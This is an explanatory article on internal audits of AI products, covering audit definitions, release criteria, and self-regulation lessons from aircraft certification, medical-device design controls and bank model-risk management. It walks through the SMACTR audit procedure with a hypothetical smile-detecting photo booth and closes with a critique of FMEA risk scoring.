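# Internal audits of AI systems: documentation, challenge datasets and release criteria as self-regulation

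## What an internal audit is and what it checks

An internal audit of an AI system is a company's check of its own product or process against criteria stated beforehand. AI developers use such audits mainly before release. A team inside the company gathers documents about the data and the model, works out how the product could fail, runs tests, and compares the results with a standard, which may be a law, an industry norm or the company's own published principles. The findings help the company decide whether to release the product, change it or abandon it.

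Aircraft makers, medical-device companies and banks audited themselves long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which later writers on AI auditing often cite, proposes a five-stage procedure for auditing an algorithm from inside the company that builds it. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The paper illustrates the procedure with a fictional case in which a consultancy, Company X, builds a smile detector for Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., a small photo-booth company that wants the camera to fire when the customer smiles. Not much can go wrong with a photo booth, so it is easy to see what an audit adds to ordinary testing.

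### A comparison with a stated criterion

The current edition of the International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. The criteria are requirements, and evidence is any verifiable record, statement or measurement relevant to them. Comparing the evidence with the criteria produces a finding of either conformity or nonconformity. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) uses "finding" only for a gap between the criterion and the actual condition.

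The criterion can come from outside the organisation or from within it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives the example of a financial audit, in which a firm such as KPMG or EY checks a company's accounts against a recognised accounting standard. ISO also accepts policies that the organisation wrote for itself, and AI companies have relied on such policies because they lack settled standards.

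To audit the booth, Company X must first state a requirement, for example that the trigger must work equally well for customers of every age. Its staff must then test the booth against that requirement, in this case with older customers, and write down the result. Staff who spend an afternoon in the booth and report that it seems fine have not audited it. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, accept employees as auditors only if they are adequately separate from the people who built the system, or if the audit process is distinct from the engineering process. Engineers who only test their own code are doing a self-assessment, a wider term for any evaluation a company makes of its own product, whether or not it meets the standard of an audit.

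Quality assurance is the practice most similar to an internal audit. It checks whether the booth does what the engineers specified, including whether the shutter fires, how quickly it fires and how often the software crashes. Raji, Smart and colleagues concede that the goals are similar and that an audit can be part of the quality-assurance workflow. For them, the difference is that an audit examines social effects and declared values, while quality assurance examines performance. That distinction is probably too sharp. The American Society for Quality's *What Is Auditing?* includes a "product audit" that checks hardware or software against specifications and customer requirements, with no ethical criteria. An independent comparison with a criterion is an audit, whatever the criterion is about. The 2020 proposal applied this kind of comparison to ethical standards.

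Model evaluation supplies measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "evaluation" as an umbrella term for methods that include benchmarks (running a model on a fixed set of test items) and red-teaming (people or automated agents trying to provoke harmful behaviour). *Audit Cards* (2025) uses it for the assessment an auditor runs on the model during the audit. An evaluation might show that the smile detector catches 96 percent of smiles, but deciding whether that is enough requires a stated criterion.

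An impact assessment examines how a product will affect people, including in ways that no written requirement covers. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a more open-ended inquiry than an audit, one that also covers the trade-offs behind a release. For the booth, assessors might ask who keeps the face images, or what happens if the client starts treating smiles as a measure of customer happiness. Audits and impact assessments are often combined. The 2020 procedure, for example, begins with a social impact assessment, and its results shape the later tests.

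Monitoring means watching the product in use, for instance by logging how often customers give up on the automatic trigger and press the button. It continues for as long as people use the product, whereas an audit reaches a conclusion on a particular date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that even an accurate audit of a frontier system (one of the most capable general-purpose models) may become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it.

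### Who does the auditing

An internal audit is a first-party audit, in which the company checks itself. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty does the checking, usually a customer or someone the customer hires. In a third-party audit, the checking is done by an outside body that is meant to be independent, such as a certifier or a regulator. Company X's own audit team would carry out a first-party audit of the smile detector. Happy-Go-Lucky would carry out a second-party audit if it tested the detector against the contract before paying. For real AI products, Raji, Xu and colleagues count many corporate AI ethics teams as first-party auditors, and the US Food and Drug Administration as a third-party auditor when it examines a medical AI tool before the tool reaches the market. Journalists and academics who expose a faulty system from outside do not conventionally count as auditors,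 although they have made some of the most consequential discoveries.

Some people would count a consultant whom the developer chooses and pays as a third party, but others would say that the payment rules this out. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract with the audited company an internal auditor. As Schuett points out, that would make METR, a research organisation that OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned to evaluate their models, an internal auditor. The narrower usage, in which the auditor is part of the company, is more helpful for asking what a company can establish about itself.

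Schuett distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". Used loosely, it means any audit that an organisation does in-house, whether of a model, an application or a procedure. In corporate governance, it is a technical term for a standing unit that evaluates whether the company's risk management, controls and governance processes work. The unit is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors, typically to its audit committee. It gives the board assurance, which the IIA defines as a statement intended to raise confidence in those processes when compared with established criteria.

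The two overlap, since a board's unit may also examine a product, but they usually check different things. At Company X, the in-house audit checks whether the smile detector is fit to ship. The board's unit would check whether the company audits the products it claims to audit and whether the findings reach anyone with the power to stop a launch, and it might do so without looking at any photographs. The unit's staff don't have to be company employees. The IIA glossary uses the term "fully outsourcing" for contracting the entire function to an outside provider. Here, "internal audit function" means the board's unit, and "internal audit" means the in-house check.

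### Product quality and the conditions for release

Product quality means that the product works for its intended users and uses. The medical-device industry has made the idea of intended use precise, and Raji, Smart and colleagues borrow its example of the tongue depressor, which differs from a Popsicle stick mainly in its intended use. An image-sorting algorithm might likewise be used to find cats or tumours, with very different risks. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, broadens the test to whether a system is fit for purpose "in its intended, likely, or actual deployment context", since a developer who tests only the intended use can miss how the system is likely to be used or is actually used.

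A product can be reliable and still fail. The classic example is a power plant that delivers electricity without interruption but pollutes the river. In the booth, a high average detection rate can conceal poor performance for one group. Suppose that 1,000 customers smile at the camera, 950 from groups that are common in the training photographs and 50 from groups that are rare in them. The detector catches 98 percent of smiles in the large group and 60 percent in the small one, or 931 plus 30 smiles, for an overall rate of 96.1 percent. If the specification requires 95 percent, the detector passes. If Company X has also promised that the booth will serve all groups about equally well, the detector fails to meet that promise because the two rates differ by 38 percentage points. Rerunning the first test won't reveal this gap because it measures only the overall rate.

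Something similar happened at the US standards agency NIST. Until 2019, its regular test of commercial face-recognition systems did not measure differences between demographic groups. According to Raji, Xu and colleagues, NIST therefore overlooked for years that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. NIST was an outside tester with no product to sell, so commercial interest cannot explain the omission. Its test lacked a criterion that required comparing demographic groups.

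Even a perfectly accurate smile detector would leave some customers without a photograph. Some autistic customers express pleasure differently, some cultures expect a straight face in a formal picture, and some people want a solemn portrait.

A deployment criterion is a condition that a system must meet before the company releases it or puts it to use. For the booth, Raji, Smart and colleagues suggest several possible conditions:

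- Company X trains a new version of the model on more varied faces.
- The automatic trigger stays off by default, and the customer has to agree on screen before it starts.
- A notice explains how the booth stores face data.

Only the first concerns the model. The default setting would rescue the customer who does not want to smile, which no retraining could do.

The paper acknowledges that it has no general answer to how close to equal performance is close enough. Safety engineers usually define a threshold below which they tolerate a risk, and the paper expresses hope for something comparable in ethics. A badly chosen criterion can also let a bad process pass an audit. ASQ gives the example of a firm that follows its order-taking procedure exactly, even though each customer's order needs changing two or three times. An auditor who checked only whether the firm followed the procedure would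 report conformity.

### Self-regulation and the three duties a law can impose

Company X regulates itself if it writes the principles, audits the detector against them and decides whether a failure matters. The internal audit is only the checking. It can also operate under rules that a legislature wrote, with a regulator who may punish a bad result, as it does in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Raji, Smart and colleagues describe internal audits in those industries as one part of a wider system of required checks.

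AI companies in 2020 had far fewer external standards to meet. By then, at least 63 public-private initiatives had issued statements of AI principles, according to a count the paper cites, but critics found such principles vague and hard to hold anyone to. An auditor cannot tell from a promise to avoid unfair bias how many missed smiles are too many. The company has to turn the promise into a criterion, and it is free to pick one that it can meet.

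A law can require a company to perform an assessment, file the result with a regulator, or publish it. A law that "requires audits" may impose only the first of these duties, though people tend to assume it imposes all three. Company X could then comply fully by auditing its booth and keeping the report to itself. If the law also required filing, officials would see the report but might keep it confidential. Customers, competitors and journalists could read it if the law required publication.

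People disagree about whether companies should publish their internal audits. NTIA, which gathered public comments on AI accountability, observed that companies often keep internal evaluations private and that outside pressure may discourage them from examining themselves rigorously. BSA, a software trade association, told the agency that mandatory disclosure would make assessments less thorough and lead them to find fewer problems. Software companies have an interest in making this argument, but it could still be true. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, suggested that AI labs doing internal audits should state publicly which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they test, and what they would do if they found one. The public would then know the criteria and the planned response even if the detailed results stayed private.

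### Why audit from the inside

People first argued for internal audits because of problems with external ones. Outside investigators had found serious faults in commercial systems, among them much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men in facial analysis. But they tended to examine systems after release, when the products had already harmed people. They could typically send inputs to a system and study its outputs, but couldn't see the training data or intermediate versions of the model, which were protected as trade secrets. Employees can inspect the data and the code, interview the engineers, and raise a problem while it is still easy to fix.

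The contrast has weakened since 2020. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested frontier models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. As of December 2025, though, most outside evaluators still had only the access ordinary users have, and a few got early or privileged access.

Internal auditors have an insider's view but less credibility, because they share an organisational interest in the product they examine. Raji, Smart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that audits could become acts of reputation management. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outside stakeholders and the public do not regard internal audits as credible or independent. The shared interest could lead auditors to conceal problems, and it can also influence what they choose to check. Critics have accused Twitter,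 Facebook and the hiring-software firm HireVue of concentrating on fairness, which is comparatively easy to measure, and drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked at all. Such an audit could miss the most important problems even if every test in it were honest. Even a good audit does not bring about change by itself. NTIA concluded that the effect of internal evaluations depends on how they circulate within the company and "how much management cares about them".

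## How aerospace, medicine and finance audit themselves

In aerospace, medicine and finance, managers have a strong reason to care what an internal check finds, because outside authorities can ground the aircraft, block the device or prosecute the chief executive. Companies still do most of the checking themselves, but they keep records that outsiders can inspect. The outsiders usually sample those records instead of repeating the work.

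### Aircraft: from requirement to code to test

The simplest aerospace tool is the design checklist, a set of questions that engineers work through to avoid overlooking known hazards. Raji and colleagues credit checklists with improving safety but warn that people designing complex software may apply them blindly. They advise against yes/no questions and want each item tied to past failures. An engineer can tick "Have you considered sensor failure?" without much thought, but has to know how the system behaves to answer "What does the autopilot do when the two airspeed sensors disagree?"

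Traceability means that engineers can follow a link from each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, and back. For software in civil aircraft, the usual standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recognises. Suppose an aircraft must warn its pilots when two airspeed sensors disagree. Engineers record this as a system requirement, then write a software requirement stating how large the disagreement must be and how long it must last to trigger the warning. More detailed requirements follow, which a programmer can code from. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not from the code, and record which requirement each test covers.

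Because the links between requirements, code and tests run both ways, they reveal requirements without tests and code that no requirement calls for. The team must write the missing tests and explain or remove the extra code. For the most critical software, testers must also show that their tests exercised every decision in the code, and someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

The rigor required depends on the consequences of a failure. For a catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board, FAA guidance sets an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. This figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has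 about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the one-in-ten-million rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

So the target applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. If all hundred types were at the limit, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one catastrophe a year. Raji and colleagues make a related point with the Borel-Cantelli lemmas, two results in probability theory. If the probabilities of independent events add up to an infinite total, infinitely many of the events will almost surely happen, and if the total is finite, only finitely many will. If people keep flying indefinitely, a constant risk per hour adds up to an infinite total, so disaster will almost surely happen eventually unless engineers keep reducing the risk.

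Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of individual parts and the ways those failures combine, using methods such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Software does not wear out, so it has no comparable failure rate for this calculation. Regulators accept a strict development process instead, which is why the paperwork matters so much.

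### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, and Congress allows it to delegate much of the work to private individuals and organisations, including the manufacturer. The manufacturer proposes a plan for showing that the design meets the rules, and the FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate. For delegated findings, authorised employees of the manufacturer examine the drawings, analyses and tests, and sign on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, these employees belong to a unit that operates under an Organization Designation Authorization. At the time of the 737 MAX investigations, the unit had about 1,500 members and the FAA office overseeing it had a few dozen.

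Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software worked as specified. The problem was Boeing's assumption, reported by the US National Transportation Safety Board in September 2019, that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unintended activation. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. On that basis it rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, so the strictest analysis did not apply.

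The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess the system independently. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had been unaware of the change.

The House transportation committee blamed the delegation itself more directly. Its final report, in September 2020, documented several cases in which Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had failed to pass on important information. These employees owed a duty to the regulator, but Boeing controlled their pay and careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of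 reporting it.

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, the FAA approves the individual members of a delegated unit, and managers who interfere with those members face penalties. The FAA must also review the assumptions about pilot behaviour behind a critical design feature before delegating the decision on whether the feature complies, which directly addresses the MCAS error.

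The pressure may not have gone away. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. The FAA had begun taking back the final sign-off on individual aircraft in 2019, starting with the MAX. It returned part of that task to Boeing in September 2025, with the two issuing the certificates in alternating weeks.

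### Medical devices: a record of every design stage

A medical-device maker starts by stating the device's intended use, because that determines how strictly the law regulates the design. US law has three risk classes, from Class I, the lowest (a tongue depressor, for example), to Class III (a deep brain implant). Makers of all Class II and Class III devices must follow design controls, which are documented procedures for turning users' needs into a finished product and checking the result. The requirement also applies to a few Class I devices, including any that software automates, according to Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a training talk from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

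Congress authorised design controls for medical devices in 1990, after the FDA had traced many recalls to poor design. According to Tartal, the agency estimated that adequate controls might have prevented 44 percent of the voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. Since 1997, device makers have had to keep records at each stage of design.

| Stage | What the maker records |
|---|---|
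| Planning | The stages of the work, who is responsible for each, the resources needed, and the method for tracing outputs back to inputs |
| Inputs | Requirements for function, performance, usability and safety, based on the intended use and the known risks |
| Outputs | Specifications, manufacturing documents, acceptance criteria, and the features essential for safe use |
| Review | The results of planned meetings between the departments involved, and the actions they propose |
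| Verification | Methods, criteria and results of the tests that compare outputs with inputs |
| Validation | Methods, criteria and results of the tests that show whether representative units serve the intended use |
| Transfer | Procedures for confirming that the factory can make the device to specification |
| Changes | How significant each change is, with its review, testing and approval before it takes effect |

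Tartal illustrates the stages with an imaginary device that first responders must carry. Users need it to be "portable", which can't be tested, so the team specifies a weight instead. Its first attempt, three pounds plus or minus one kilogram, mixes units, so the team corrects the tolerance to one pound. At a design review, the team realises that coast guard crews will use the device at sea and will have other equipment to carry, so it adds a new input requiring the device to fit into a standard emergency bag.

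In verification, the maker then checks whether the device meets the specified weight and fits into the bag. In validation, it checks whether crews who carry the device on real duty find the weight acceptable and the device useful. Tartal describes verification as confirming that the maker made the product correctly, and validation as confirming that it made the correct product. The MAX's flight software shows why both matter, because it could meet its written requirements even though those requirements were wrong about the pilots.

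Makers used to keep these records in a design history file, along with an extensive hazard analysis that they had to update as new risks came to light. An FDA rule in force since 2 February 2026 adopts the international standard ISO 13485 and renames this file the "design and development file". The "device master record", which contained the instructions for building the device, is now the "medical device file". The FDA (2024) described the new record-keeping requirements as substantively similar to the old ones, so mostly the names have changed. Writers on AI auditing, including Raji and colleagues, generally use the older term "design history file".

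To enforce these requirements, the FDA makes manufacturers put design controls in place before they start a clinical study or apply to market a device. It also inspects manufacturers on a schedule based on risk, and since February its inspectors may read internal audit reports as well as design records. If a company delays, limits or refuses an inspection, the law treats its devices as adulterated even if nothing is physically wrong with them, according to the FDA's inspection manual, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026).

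Good records do not guarantee that anyone acts on them, but they can let outsiders reconstruct what a company knew and when. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines, many of them for sleep apnoea, because the foam that muffled their noise could break down and release particles and gases into the patient's airway. FDA inspectors then found at least 14 assessments and test reports in the company's files, dated from 2016 to early 2021, which indicated that it was aware of possible foam degradation. They also judged its risk analysis inadequate. Philips has since reported that its later tests point to no appreciable harm for most users. In April 2024 a US court approved an agreement that restricted the company's sales of new machines until it had met the FDA's conditions.

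### Finance: controls over the accounts

Accountants faced an early version of the problem AI auditors now have. When companies computerised their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and worked "around the computer", as Raji and colleagues recount. In the 1970s, a fraud at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new law against foreign bribery pushed companies to build checks into their accounting systems. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, made top executives personally answerable for those checks.

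An internal control is a procedure that prevents or catches an error in the accounts. For example, a company might bar the employee who approves a payment from editing the supplier's bank details. Each year, management works out which accounts could mislead investors if they were wrong, lists what could go wrong in each, identifies the controls that should stop it, and tests whether those controls work. A gap in the controls is a material weakness if it leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant misstatement will get through. Management cannot declare its controls effective if even one material weakness exists.

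The company publishes the results of its assessment of financial controls in its annual report. At larger listed companies, an outside accounting firm must also give an opinion on the controls. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify each quarterly and annual report, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. Most AI products come with no comparable certification.

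### Finance: checking the models

Banks also audit mathematical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will default or how much a portfolio could lose in a day. This is the closest precedent for auditing AI, because a model can produce a precise and plausible number that is wrong. US regulators set out the practice in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7, and its main steps remain in use.

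A bank first compiles an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail to understand their risks. For each important model, reviewers examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the theory, assumptions and data suit the purpose. A model of loan defaults built only on data from years of low unemployment might fail this check before anyone runs it. Outcomes analysis then compares predictions with events. If the model predicted that 2 percent of a group of loans would default and 5 percent did, the bank has to find out why and may have to rebuild the model. Validation generally takes place before first use, and monitoring continues afterwards because markets and customers change.

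At every stage, the bank needs what regulators call effective challenge, meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the influence to get it changed. The bank's internal auditors generally check whether validation is done properly rather than validating models themselves. This division of labour is part of what auditors call the three-lines model.

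JPMorgan Chase had such a process when its "London Whale" trades lost more than $6 billion in 2012. That January, nine months after regulators issued SR 11-7, the bank's reviewers approved a new model for measuring the portfolio's risk. A US Senate investigation found that the new model halved the reported risk, from $132 million to $66 million, just as the traders were increasing their positions. The bank's internal inquiry later found that the model ran on spreadsheets, with data copied in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility the model used. A reviewer who independently recalculated a few results would have had a good chance of finding the error.

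### The 2026 guidance and the gap around AI

On 17 April 2026 three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the steps above but gives banks more freedom in how they carry them out. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets; the old threshold was $1 billion. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, reports that regulators removed detailed passages on back-testing, internal auditors' tasks, and the separation of validators from developers in reporting lines and pay. Banks had complained that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially to small banks.

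The regulators now hold that the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. JPMorgan's case partly supports this view, since the bank's separate review group approved a faulty model. But the Boeing survey suggests that people whose careers depend on the developer find it harder to be rigorous. A bank that merges its development and review teams will need another way to protect its reviewers.

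Examiners can also no longer fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The regulators state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but in a footnote they keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

Generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, are outside the scope. The regulators explain that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Older kinds of machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applications, remain covered. For the excluded systems, banks must rely on their general risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised in its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a request for information on banks' use of AI would come "in the near future".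 The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that state attorneys general would prefer Congress to go in the opposite direction.

One of the three regulators has since filled part of the gap. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems, which it calls "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, documentation and internal audit. It ranks systems by what could happen if they failed, not by how sophisticated they are. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no enforceable standards, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory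 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Banks may adapt the older model-risk practices to systems that change quickly, give different answers to the same question, or receive continuous updates from a vendor.

### What does not carry over easily to AI

Those three properties cause problems well beyond banking. Aerospace and medical-device engineers begin with written requirements, but AI developers often have very few. They train a model on examples and find out much of what it can do afterwards. Raji and colleagues note that problems may become apparent only after release, partly because nobody wrote down what the system was supposed to do. A device maker can define "portable" as a weight, but "helpful" is much harder to define in measurable terms, especially for a general-purpose model whose customers will choose its uses.

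Even a clear requirement is difficult to trace into a neural network. An aircraft engineer can point to the lines of code that produce the airspeed warning. The developer of a smile detector has a file of numerical weights, and usually no particular weights correspond to the rule that older customers must get equal treatment. An auditor can still usefully link the requirement to the training data and to a test, but the data can be hard to trace too, because the origin of large datasets is often uncertain.

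Traceability also tells aircraft engineers which tests to repeat after a change. Machine-learning engineers can't narrow down the tests this way, because training mixes all the data together and an adjustment made for one purpose can alter behaviour anywhere. Google researchers cited by Raji and colleagues described this as "changing anything changes everything". If the smile detector's developers add photographs of older people, they may improve its results for that group but worsen them for children. They have to rerun every test they care about, and will still miss any change those tests don't cover.

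Testing alone cannot provide anything close to the level of confidence expected in aerospace. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 on inputs like those tested. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. Aircraft engineers avoid this by calculating reliability from well-understood parts, which AI developers do not yet have. The FDA reminds device makers that "quality cannot be inspected or tested into products," which is difficult advice for AI developers to follow because they rely so heavily on testing finished models.

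These auditing practices are harder to apply to AI because teams release a version, watch what happens and revise it, while the older industries still rely partly on development in fixed stages, each with its own documents and approval. Raji and colleagues suggest that internal auditors help engineers reconstruct missing documents. Reconstructed documents are better than none, but they are weak evidence of what people knew when they made a decision.

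Regulators can partly adapt to products that change after approval. Under guidance completed in December 2024, the FDA lets the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a device with a narrow intended use, such as finding tumours in scans, because the manufacturer can predict most of the updates it will want. The developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to write such a plan, since it often does not know what the next version can do until it has trained it.

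## An AI audit step by step

Raji and colleagues designed their 2020 procedure for developers whose requirements are less detailed than an aircraft maker's. Its name, SMACTR, comes from its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document or record that the audit uses or produces. They apply the procedure to two hypothetical products, the smile-triggered photo booth and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. The audit findings are also hypothetical, although some child-welfare agencies do use such screening tools.

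| Stage | What goes in | Who does the work | What comes out | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product's requirements and the company's principles | Auditors, with an ethics review board | An ethical review and a social impact assessment | Which possible harms to investigate |
| Mapping | Existing records and interviews with staff | Auditors, with the product team's help | Maps of the system and the people involved, interview findings, a first FMEA | Which risks to test first |
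| Artifact collection | Documents about the data, model and design | The product team supplies them and auditors check them | A completed checklist | Whether the records are complete enough to review |
| Testing | The system, its records and the ranked risks | Auditors | Test results and an ethical risk chart | Which principles the product endangers, and how urgently |
| Reflection | The test results and the principles | Auditors and engineers | A mitigation plan, a design history file and a summary report | Whether to release, change or abandon the product |

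### The photo booth and the screening tool

Company X's five principles cover transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. During scoping, its auditors ask whom the product will affect, look at what happened with similar products, and bring in independent experts and people from marginalised groups, who may notice assumptions that the developers share. They hardly touch the software at this stage. The worst they foresee for the booth is that some customers feel excluded or go home dissatisfied, whereas a bad screening tool could contribute to a child's death or the break-up of a family.

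Auditors begin mapping by recording who was responsible for what and interviewing the people who built the product, because decisions that are sensible on their own can cause trouble together. For example, an engineer might choose celebrity photographs because they come with smile labels, without knowing that the client's customers are mostly pensioners. The auditors also start the FMEA, a list of possible failures ranked by priority. For the booth, these include failing to recognise the way some customers smile. The screening tool can raise false alarms, which overwhelm staff and may separate a family that could have recovered, or miss a case, which may leave a child injured or dead. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, and Raji and colleagues want the company to state the values behind that choice.

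In artifact collection, the auditors check that they have the expected documents, including a datasheet, which describes a dataset, and a model card, which states a model's uses, results and limits. The booth's detector was trained on CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 face photographs. CelebA's datasheet shows a fairly even split between women and men (58 to 42 percent) but a shortage of older faces (22 percent over 45).

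The datasheet also gives skin tone, but Raji and colleagues swap the figures. They print 14.2 percent lighter-skinned and 85.8 percent darker-skinned, while their source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), gives the reverse. The error would matter in a real audit, because one proposed remedy for the booth is to add photographs of under-represented groups. A team that trusted the datasheet would add lighter-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse. To catch the error, an auditor has to compare the datasheet with its source, not just check that it is present.

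The auditors then test the system with inputs chosen to provoke the failures in the FMEA. For the booth, these are photographs designed to confuse the detector. For the screening tool, the auditors use varied profiles of families and check whether the scores depend on details that correlate with race or income. In the invented results, the booth works less well for some under-represented groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk. Both products also put privacy at risk, since one handles images of faces and the other records about children.

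The auditors enter these findings in the ethical risk chart and grade each risk high, mid or low by likelihood and severity. They take severity from the earlier assessments and interviews. They estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurred in testing, which is a weak basis because they chose inputs they hoped would cause failures. If 30 of 100 trick photographs fool the detector, the auditors would still need a representative sample to estimate how often it will fail with ordinary customers.

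In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and work out a mitigation plan with the engineers. The booth can go ahead once Company X has retrained the detector, made the automatic trigger opt-in and added the privacy notice. Surprisingly, these conditions do not include repeating the tests on the retrained detector. The company might also decide that the booth treats a smile as a good pose for a photograph rather than a sign of happiness. That description could be fair, but it would also remove an objection without changing the software.

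Company X could suspend or cancel the screening tool project before then if it doubts that anyone should use such a tool, or that its team can carry out the mitigation plan.

All the documents go into an algorithmic design history file, modelled on the one for medical devices, and the auditors summarise it in their final report. The file should let a later reader reconstruct the main decisions. Raji and colleagues also want it to show that the company followed its values and that the product's benefits outweigh its risks. These purposes can conflict, because people who compile a file to prove a conclusion have a reason to leave out evidence against it.

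### Scoring failures with FMEA

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists what each part of a product or process should do, how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have, and how anyone would notice. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applies the classic version to AI. In that version, the team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest-rated failures first.

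Multiplying the scores can give a sensible result. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* scores two possible causes of a faulty prediction by a medical AI system. A hardware failure is rare, fairly serious and easy to notice, so it gets 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. A model that is not robust gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, largely because staff would find the error very hard to detect.

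But suppose the child-abuse tool has two faults. It occasionally loses a report about a child in danger, which the team rates 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection. It also often displays addresses in the wrong format, which the team rates 3, 6 and 4. Multiplying the ratings gives 54 for the lost report and 72 for the address format, so the team would fix the addresses first.

However, the ratings are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no distances. A failure rated 8 is worse than one rated 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could relabel the severity of the lost report as 15 instead of 9 without changing the order of any two severities. That would raise its product to 90 and move it to the top of the ranking. Because the ranking depends on arbitrary labels, it is a poor guide to what to fix.

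*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes further problems, drawing on earlier engineering criticism. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores, and 24 combinations give a score of 72. One is the address fault, and another is a failure of severity 9 that happens often (8) but is easy to detect (1). Most people would treat the two very differently. Small disagreements about a rating also affect the score unevenly. If the other two ratings are both 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points, but if they are 3 and 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24.

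Car makers have largely moved away from the multiplied score. In 2019, the American and German industry bodies AIAG and VDA issued a joint FMEA handbook that replaced it with a table of "action priorities". A team looks up its three ratings in the table to get a high, medium or low priority, with most weight on severity, then occurrence, then detection. Both faults in the example come out low, so the address format no longer outranks the lost report. The difference is clearer if both faults are harder to detect. With detection ratings of 7 for the lost report and 10 for the address format, the old scores are 126 and 180, but the table makes the lost report a high priority and leaves the address format low. The table still depends on people's ratings, but not on the assumption that they can be meaningfully multiplied.

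Other engineers have tried to automate the ratings. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews several such attempts, including one that trained models on 1,532 recorded failures. Automation could make scores more consistent, but a model trained to predict the multiplied score will reproduce that score's flaws.

### Audits of real systems

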